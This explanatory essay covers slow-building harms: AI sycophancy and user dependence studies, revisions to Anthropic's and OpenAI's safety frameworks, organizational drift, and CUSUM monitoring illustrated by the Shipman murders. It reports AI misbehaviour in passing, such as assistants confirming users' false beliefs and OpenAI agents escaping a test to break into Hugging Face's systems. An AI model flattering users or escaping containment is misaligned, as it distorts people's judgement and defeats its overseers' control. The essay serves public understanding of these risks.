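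Most protesters were probably not in that kind of danger. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is still over a million people out of more than 800 million. GPT-4o's warmth may have been a risk for them. The clinicians' comparison did not cover people who wanted a lively partner for writing fiction, and they may have been right to complain.

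OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company was determined to go ahead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day, according to OpenAI (2026), which had made its newer models warmer in response to the first protest. Users thus resisted the sudden removal effectively, but resisted much less after six months in which most had moved on. The replacement had also improved, so the two removals differed in more than speed. The 0.1% figure may understate how many people wanted GPT-4o, since only paying users had got it back.

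### How a small error can grow

An assistant can also affect its users without any change to the product. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, and their answers leaned slightly towards sad. The researchers trained an AI system on these answers, and its answers leaned further towards sad. Other people then saw the system's answers while making their own judgements, and they too began to see more sadness.

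Biases grew significantly more in these exchanges than when people learned from other people. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI influenced them. According to The Debrief, they were less easily influenced when the researchers told them the AI's answers came from a person, probably because people expect AI to be more accurate.

Suppose people start with an error *b*, an AI trained on their answers multiplies it by *a*, and people who see the AI's answers move a fraction *f* of the way towards them. Their new error is:

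new error = *b* × (1 + *f* × (*a* − 1))

If the AI doubles errors (*a* = 2) and people move a quarter of the way (*f* = 0.25), each round makes the error 25% larger. An error of 2 points becomes 2.5 after one round and 6.1 after five, though none of those rounds adds more than about 1.2 points.

The same formula can also describe a benefit. An AI that halves people's errors (*a* = 0.5) would reduce the error from 2 points to about 1 over five rounds. Glickman and Sharot found that accurate AI improved people's judgement. The calculation assumes that developers keep retraining the AI on its users' answers and that people keep following it as closely, neither of which is certain outside a laboratory. People may also correct themselves once an error starts to harm them.

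### Fractions with and without help

Grace Liu and Rachit Dubey, who worked together on the charts of the freezing lake, later tested what happens when people lose an AI assistant they have just been using. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, everyone was given 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the answers, for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. A control group worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

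The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. These are the results for the final three problems, which both groups did without help:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
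| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an AI assistant could meet that threshold without being able to do fractions. This rule removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the remaining control participants were probably better at maths than those in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The difference in solved problems shrank to six percentage points, or about one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

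How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who reported using it mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the 37 people in the AI group who reported not using it solved 89%. The control group also worked without AI, so these 37 may have been more determined.

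Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone begins to feel unusually hard. This would be a moving baseline for effort. They compare the danger to the boiling frog, because each request for help seems harmless and the accumulated loss may be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices. But their experiments did not test whether the losses add up. Each session took about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have vanished by the next day. The AI group had possibly lost no ability and only missed the practice that the control group got.

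### When approval fails as a signal

Liu and colleagues could detect a loss because they knew the right answers. It is harder to tell whether an assistant has distorted someone's view of their marriage or career. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They called a conversation disempowering if it made a person's beliefs less accurate, led them to judgements that did not reflect their own values, or led them to act against those values. Since they seldom knew what happened afterwards, they mostly measured the potential for such harm. An AI model rated each conversation so nobody had to read users' private messages.

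According to Anthropic, a severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Typical cases included Claude confirming a user's theory of persecution, declaring someone's partner "toxic", or writing romantic messages that the user sent unchanged. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk. These rates are approximate. The AI's ratings were usually within one level of a person's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

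The researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made a judgement they regretted. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote, then told it that the words were not their own. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings.

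Approval fails as a safeguard here partly because users often rate a conversation before they see its consequences. Someone who asks an assistant whether a friend has betrayed them and is told "yes" may feel understood and click thumbs-up before the friendship ends. Many who regret it later will never change the rating. False beliefs cause a more lasting problem, because people judge the conversation by the belief it gave them. Someone convinced that the neighbours are spies will be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it, and will have no reason to object until something else corrects the belief.

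Experiments suggest that people like being agreed with even when it does them no good. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, yet also made them trust and prefer the AI more. A developer that trains its models on approval could therefore reward the sycophancy it ought to remove, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

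That outcome is not inevitable. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and had the program choose among up to 32 responses to each. Its choices did not substantially reduce or increase disempowering answers. The high ratings may also reflect gratitude for harmless help, since risky conversations often concern personal troubles. In addition, people who rate conversations are not typical users.

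### Hypotheses about longer use

Several papers describe how an assistant might change someone over months. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognitive drift" to mean a gradual and often unnoticed change in a person's beliefs, confidence or standards of evidence through repeated use of AI. In "behavioral drift", the person's conduct changes too. A user who once explored political arguments with a chatbot might begin to share its claims without checking them. The paper suggests that relatives who never use AI could then pick up the same lower standards. These ideas are conjectures, and the paper presents no new data.

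*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether their latest quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. The paper argues that safety tests neglect such harms because they examine single answers or look for identifiable incidents. It is a position paper and does not assume that repeated use is harmful. It cites studies of AI companions that found brief reductions in loneliness after use over the course of a week. It also notes that isolated users may have turned to the assistant because they were already isolated.

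Dohnány et al. propose a mechanism for vulnerable users, in which the chatbot and the person strengthen each other's beliefs until the person loses touch with other views. The Anthropic data give this some support. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorted beliefs, most grew worse as users built on each confirmation. But most conversations in which people handed over moral judgements or personal decisions stayed at about the same level. The researchers had selected these conversations for being risky, and they did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The data therefore cannot show whether people drift over months, or how many recover between conversations.

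### Evidence from weeks and months

The experiments by Liu and colleagues lasted minutes, and the Anthropic researchers mostly saw single conversations. Studies of longer use measure slower effects more directly, but the causes of those effects are often harder to establish.

The strongest of these is about school mathematics. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some of them practise with GPT-4 over several lessons. When those students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had the AI. Another group, whose version gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, avoided most of the loss. This is compatible with the better results of the hint users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment.

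Doctors who use AI may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI that helps to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Patients would have no way of noticing this large decline among experienced specialists. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the difference.

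In Anthropic's records of user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer but declined towards the end of the year. Anthropic could not explain the overall rise. Claude may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles. As models improved, users may also have complained less about simple mistakes, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. Anthropic reports that sycophancy itself has been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

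OpenAI also had early evidence about heavy use. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial of nearly a thousand people, in which those who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, more than four months after the study appeared, whereas it had begun withdrawing the flattering update within four days. Doubts about the study may justify some of that delay.

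## How AI developers' safety rules have changed, version by version

ChatGPT's users could tell that the April 2025 update was worse because they had talked to the previous version a few days earlier. Few people know an AI company's safety framework that well. These frameworks are a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities call for which precautions. To spot a change, someone has to compare two long documents. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have since rewritten their rules, but anyone can still read the first versions and compare later ones with them.

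### The first promises

Anthropic's policy matched each level of danger with a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon needed ASL-3, which included stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised that if those safeguards were not ready, it would stop training more powerful models until they were.

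Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. The tests were meant to flag a model while it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of that point by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5.

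OpenAI rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It would release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was medium or lower, and would go on developing one only if that risk was high or lower.

The table shows the main changes since then. Most of the Anthropic entries come from the revision log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the 2025 OpenAI entry draws on the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and press reports.

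| Date | Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Six months between tests instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level |
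| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Risks from misaligned models used inside the company | Persuasion; the "medium" ceiling; rules may relax if a rival releases a dangerous model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | – | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular public risk reports; outside review of some of them; published safety goals | Unconditional promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
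| April–May 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3 | The company's oversight trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Public reports must show where Anthropic has removed material | Full reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Compulsory monitoring when training its most capable models | – |

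Anthropic's policy was still version 3.4 on 2 December 2026. OpenAI was still applying version 2 in September and does not appear to have published a replacement since.

### Reasons and reactions

Most of Anthropic's reasons for the 2024 changes were practical. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold margin, because nobody knew how to predict it confidently. The company concluded that the three-month deadline had encouraged hasty testing. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates these policies, lowered Anthropic's score because general descriptions had replaced precise thresholds.

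Anthropic also decided that ASL-3 was not needed for a model that could survive and copy itself at the level the company had first considered. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made a similar change six months later, moving autonomous replication to a list of dangers for further research. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that models acting on their own could already do damage outside the laboratory, though it did not involve self-replication.

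In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model. The company called the promise needlessly complex, since dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of quietly backpedalling.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations. The first version of the framework had described a critical level of persuasion, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing because he did not think it could leave society to deal with persuasion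 at that level.

Removing the "medium" ceiling was a fairly small change. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken steps to reduce the danger, but the old ceiling had also applied to the risk left after safeguards. The provision about rivals was a bigger change. OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would say publicly that it was doing so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed that the company's list of changes didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to test customized versions of its models. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new attention to misalignment but argued that the framework was not much of a commitment, because it generally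 didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic's smallest revision drew one of the sharper complaints. On 14 May 2025, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that terrorists were more likely to get help by tricking a public chatbot than by stealing one. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it.

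The largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back regardless of what others did. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe, but acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told the magazine he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger would grow without any single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic did not restore the promise.

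### The total since 2023

Both companies' rules about what would force them to stop are looser than the originals. Anthropic now promises to delay only what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. The promise applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It does not apply if a rival with an equally powerful model lacks such measures, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

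Anthropic has also had trouble defining the pace of progress. In its example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The July 2026 revision clarified that only the overall pace counts. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help but AI keeps it at ninefold, AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been (3 × 3 = 9), but this part of the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The other part would still apply if AI could replace the researchers.

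Anthropic's rules about competitors changed a great deal in small steps. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version, which does not appear in that year's change log, let it lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. By 2026 competitors' conduct had become the main reason for rewriting the policy.

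Each version is also easier to compare with the previous one than with the first. Anthropic's policy requires it to record differences from the previous version, and it publishes marked-up copies of its minor revisions. Its website lists none for the two big rewrites, in 2024 and 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so a patient reader can still compare them.

The rules have become stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of the total risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must say when a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Employees can report violations anonymously, and the company will not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as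 ASL-3 for models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. OpenAI's framework now covers the danger of misaligned models inside the company, which the first version barely mentioned.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI's original rules would have stopped its most powerful release. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model, Astra, as critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI released Astra with stronger safeguards. The 2023 rules would have allowed the release only if those safeguards brought the risk down to medium, but the framework no longer uses that measure.

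### Four causes of past disasters

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show four features that preceded earlier disasters: pressure to keep producing, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and weakening independent oversight. Besides Challenger, they examine the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Operators at Three Mile Island had got used to handling minor faults informally, so they did not understand what was happening when a valve stuck open. Boeing had gradually given a piece of software that relied on a single sensor more power over the plane's controls, and judged each change acceptable.

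They mainly claim that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, as Vaughan argued about NASA. The evidence that AI companies have the four features is uneven.

**Production pressure.** OpenAI and Anthropic now take competitors into account in their safety rules, which is good evidence that competition affects them. But they have also accepted delays. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, so the same chips do about 17% less work (1 − 1/1.2). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to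 improve safety*). Companies that cared only about speed would not have accepted these delays, though a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

**False assurance from past success.** OpenAI had underestimated what the model that escaped could do, so it was not monitoring that model. This fits the pattern, although an underestimate need not come from earlier successes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that experience with previous models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. NASA reasoned in a similar way about its O-rings. However, the report also uses other evidence, such as direct tests of the new models, and lists among its limitations that models could change suddenly with scale.

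**Structural secrecy.** Since July 2026, fewer of Anthropic's staff have been entitled to see its full risk reports. The company says some details are too sensitive to share widely as it grows. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team that same month, and says OpenAI denies it. The original framework had made that team responsible for testing models and reporting on the dangers. Barkett and colleagues also cite researchers who left and accused their employers of putting products before safety, and there were further resignations in 2026. Those departures show that some warnings failed to change decisions, but senior managers may have heard them and disagreed. Outsiders, however, can now read far more about these companies' risks than they could in 2023.

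**Weakening oversight.** Barkett and colleagues think this is perhaps the most advanced of the four, but in 2023 there was no outside oversight to weaken, because the companies wrote their own rules, ran their own tests and judged the results. They still do most of this, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside scrutiny has nonetheless increased since 2023. In November 2026 four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, began assessments inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic also works with evaluators who have access similar to that of its employees.

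Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happened because the cases ended in disaster. The cases therefore cannot show how often drift ends badly, and neither can Vaughan's evidence. The dangerous properties of an AI model are also harder to define than damage to an O-ring, which an engineer can measure. AI companies talk about their own risks much more than NASA or Boeing did, though that may not be enough to prevent them.

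### Learning or drift

Revising a rule can be a sign of learning. Nobody had run a policy like Anthropic's before 2023, and the sixfold margin required a prediction that its researchers found they could not make. A company that kept such a rule would have had to pretend to follow it. Safety engineers in older industries also revise their standards, usually guided by decades of accident records.

A margin can still be necessary even if it is impossible to measure. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how much more capable future models would be. A more cautious company might have tested more often or assumed the danger was closer. NASA's managers had a similar lack of data on how O-rings performed in the cold, and they treated it as permission to launch.

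Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at what prompts each revision. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, changes should follow competitive events, the rules should become more permissive, and allowances for competitors should become more entrenched. The paper leaves the full test to future research, but the record so far contains evidence of both. Anthropic's 2024 changes mostly followed its own experience of testing, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after a breach, while the growing allowance for competitors fits the paper's account of drift.

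This test has a weakness, because a competitor's behaviour can also be relevant to safety. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a developer achieves less by holding back. Anthropic's argument in February 2026 could therefore be sincere and correct and still look like drift.

The timing of a change relative to the limit may be more revealing. A company that loosens a rule years before any model comes near the limit has less to gain than one that does so just before a launch. Anthropic's change to insider security in May 2025 looks bad on this measure. The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though it believed Claude Opus 4.6 had not. But it had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its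 models, similar to the analysis it would have had to do if a model had crossed the threshold, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

Internal drafts would help settle the question. If they showed that engineers had proposed a change long before a deadline or a rival's launch, and for the reason the company later gave, that would suggest the change came from learning. It would also help if companies stated in advance what evidence would make them restore a rule they had dropped, and then restored it when that evidence appeared.

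### What counts as safety

The meaning of "safety" has also been changing. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) compared the word's use in AI with an older engineering definition, in which a safe system poses no unacceptable risk to people's health, property or the environment. They found that AI safety had widened to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. Haslam described the same concept creep in words such as bullying and trauma. Fearnley and Habli do not judge whether the change is progress. A wider definition can draw attention to overlooked harms, but concern about mild harms may also distract from severe ones.

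Some of this may not be change over time, because part of the comparison is between two fields. Many of the people who founded AI safety research worried about extinction from the start, and for them bias and wellbeing are the newer additions.

The wider meaning of "safety" makes it harder to judge companies by how much safety work they do. A developer could publish more about emotional dependence and fairness every year while weakening its rules on biological weapons, and its total output on "safety" would still grow. The two frameworks partly avoid this problem because they cover only severe or catastrophic harm. But that restriction was also OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion, so a narrow definition can also exclude a danger.

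### Auditors under the White House accord

An outside body could hold companies to their earlier promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.) On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

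The accord goes beyond the original frameworks by applying to several competitors at once. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because it did not want to be the only company holding back, and a common standard could partly solve that problem. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and calls for laws on testing, auditing and the speed of AI development. Such laws would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

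But the companies can leave a voluntary agreement, and an auditor who depends on them for work may hesitate to criticize them. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and the regulator's managers overruled concerns raised by their own engineers. Anthropic offers some protection against this by barring reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company and letting them publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details.

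Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it follows its main procedures, but the review will not cover whether the results are safe. If auditors check a company only against its current rules, it can pass every year while the rules get weaker. To catch this, they would also need to compare the current rules with the 2023 versions and ask the company to justify the whole difference.

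## The Shipman murders: what a running total of deaths would have shown

Comparing a company's current safety rules with its first ones takes patience. But if people can count what matters, they can use a simple calculation to compare the present with the past. Statisticians have tested this approach on the crimes of Harold Shipman, a family doctor in northern England who murdered patients for more than two decades. Most of his victims were elderly, so a single death rarely seemed strange, and he signed the death certificates himself.

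A public inquiry examined 888 cases. It found that Shipman had killed 215 patients between March 1975 and June 1998 and suspected him of killing 45 more, according to the Shipman Inquiry's *Sixth Report* (2005). After looking at his earlier years as a hospital doctor, the inquiry's chairman put the total at about 250, according to the Health Foundation.

England already had several checks on deaths. A registrar recorded each one, a second doctor had to sign before most cremations, and a coroner could investigate anything suspicious. These checks dealt with one death at a time, and Shipman made each one look natural. The Shipman Inquiry's Third Report concluded that they had neither deterred him nor detected his crimes.

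### Sixteen cremation forms

Doctors at the Brooke Practice, across the road from Shipman's surgery in Hyde, near Manchester, often provided the second signature on his cremation forms. In March 1998 one of them, Linda Reynolds, told the coroner that Shipman had signed 16 of these forms in three months. Her practice had about three times as many patients as his, but only 14 of them had died in that time. Shipman's patients were therefore dying at more than three times the rate of hers (16/14 × 3 = 3.4). The true gap was wider, because the 16 did not include patients who had died in hospital or been buried.

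A local funeral director had noticed that elderly women who had not seemed ill were repeatedly being found dead at home, alone and fully dressed, often by Shipman himself. Reynolds suggested that Shipman might be either a devoted doctor who kept dying patients out of hospital or a doctor who was killing them.

People had noticed the deaths, thought something was wrong, discussed it with each other and told someone with the power to act. The police still closed the case on 17 April, and the Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003) explains why. Detective Inspector David Smith had no experience of such a case and did not ask for help. He left his interview with Reynolds without understanding why the death rates mattered. Shipman had certified 31 deaths in the previous six months, but Smith received only 19 or 20 of the certificates, probably because of a mistake at the register office. He did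 not realize that this was too few to match Reynolds's figures.

Alan Banks, a medical adviser to the health authority, then looked through the records of 14 of the dead. He knew and respected Shipman, and nobody had told him about the death rates. Banks assumed that in a real pattern, every case would have every suspicious feature. When he found exceptions, he decided there was no pattern, although 13 of the 14 were women and Shipman had been present around the time of death in ten of the cases.

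Smith also missed more direct evidence. When Reynolds spoke to Smith, two of Shipman's victims were still at the undertakers', and tests would have found morphine, but Smith never discussed an autopsy with the coroner. He also didn't check the national police computer, which would have shown Shipman's convictions for drug offences in the 1970s. He told Reynolds that he had found nothing to confirm her suspicions and mentioned the lack of a motive, but he didn't explain the difference in death rates.

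Gossip may have done more than the investigation to interrupt the killings. On 2 April the funeral director's father, who trusted Shipman, told him that people were talking about how many of his patients had died. The Inquiry believes Shipman stopped killing for a while as a result. He killed three more women in May and June. The last was Kathleen Grundy. He had forged her will to leave himself everything, and her daughter went to the police.

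### Adding up small departures

Reynolds had made a single comparison, and the people who investigated it never grasped its importance. A running total, or CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), makes such a comparison at regular intervals and keeps the result. The method comes from industrial quality control, but it works for anything countable, from faulty machine parts to an AI system's mistakes. In its simplest form:

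*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the latest reading and *m* is the fixed baseline, the level to expect if nothing is wrong. Subtracting the allowance *k* each time keeps ordinary ups and downs from building up. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero, so a long good spell cannot hide a later bad one. The chart signals when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*.

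Suppose a quantity drifts upwards by 0.1 standard deviations a period, where the standard deviation measures the usual spread of readings. This example uses *m* = 0, *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 5, and leaves out chance variation for now.

| Period | Reading | Reading minus allowance | Running total | Reading minus average of previous five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
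| 6 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.45 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 5.00 | 0.3 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 6.05 (signal) | 0.3 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.75 | – | 0.3 |

The total reaches 5 exactly in period 12 and exceeds it in period 13, when the reading itself is still an unremarkable 1.3.

A more familiar rule is to wait for one extreme reading. *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance*, by Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, describes the version devised by Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of industrial quality control, who set his limits three standard deviations from the average. His charts can also signal unusual patterns, but with the same drift, no single reading reaches the three-standard-deviation limit until period 30.

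The last column uses a moving baseline, like the bus passengers who remember only the last five years. The average of the previous five readings always lags 0.3 behind the present one, so a rule that requires a gap of 3 never signals. Adding up these gaps would hardly help, because each contributes only 0.05 after the allowance and the total would take about a hundred periods to pass 5.

Running totals are especially good at detecting small changes that persist, as Rasmussen et al. (2018) point out in a paper on hospital deaths. For several years, Shipman's killing was a change of this kind. According to Thomas in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, about ten more of his patients died each year in the early 1990s than expected, an excess of 1.7 standard deviations. Without chance variation, no single year at that level would break the three-standard-deviation rule, but the running total in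 the example would gain 1.45 a year and signal in the fourth year.

### The price of speed

Real readings jump about, and sometimes a run of bad luck will push the total over the limit although nothing has changed. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average wait for such a false alarm, if readings vary independently around the baseline in a bell curve:

average wait ≈ (e^*a* − *a* − 1) / (2*k*²), where *a* = 2*k* × (*h* + 1.166)

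With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 5, *a* is 3.083 and the wait is (21.8 − 3.1 − 1) / 0.125, or about 142 periods. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the real one:

| Limit *h* | Period in which the drift signals, without noise | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 40 periods |
| 5 | 13 | 142 periods |
| 8 | 15 | 738 periods |

The single-reading rule gives a false alarm about once in 741 periods, so comparing period 13 with period 30 was unfair. A fair comparison sets the running total's limit at 8, and the running total still signals in period 15. Noise narrows that lead, however, because one unusually high reading would set off the single-reading rule by period 19 about half the time.

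The average wait for a false alarm is 142 periods, but one is certain to come eventually and often comes well before the average, as Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011) note. Here the chance of at least one in the first hundred periods is roughly even. Monitoring more people produces more false alarms. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so charts with these settings, updated once a year, would eventually produce about 190 false alarms annually.

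A high death count can have innocent causes other than chance. A surgeon who takes the riskiest cases will lose more patients than a colleague who turns them away. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) sets out a version of the CUSUM that adjusts for this risk. A surgeon whose ten patients each have a 20% chance of dying should expect two deaths, while one whose ten patients each have a 2% chance should expect 0.2. If each surgeon lost two patients, the first surgeon's excess would stay the same and the second's would rise by 1.8.

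### When a chart would have caught Shipman

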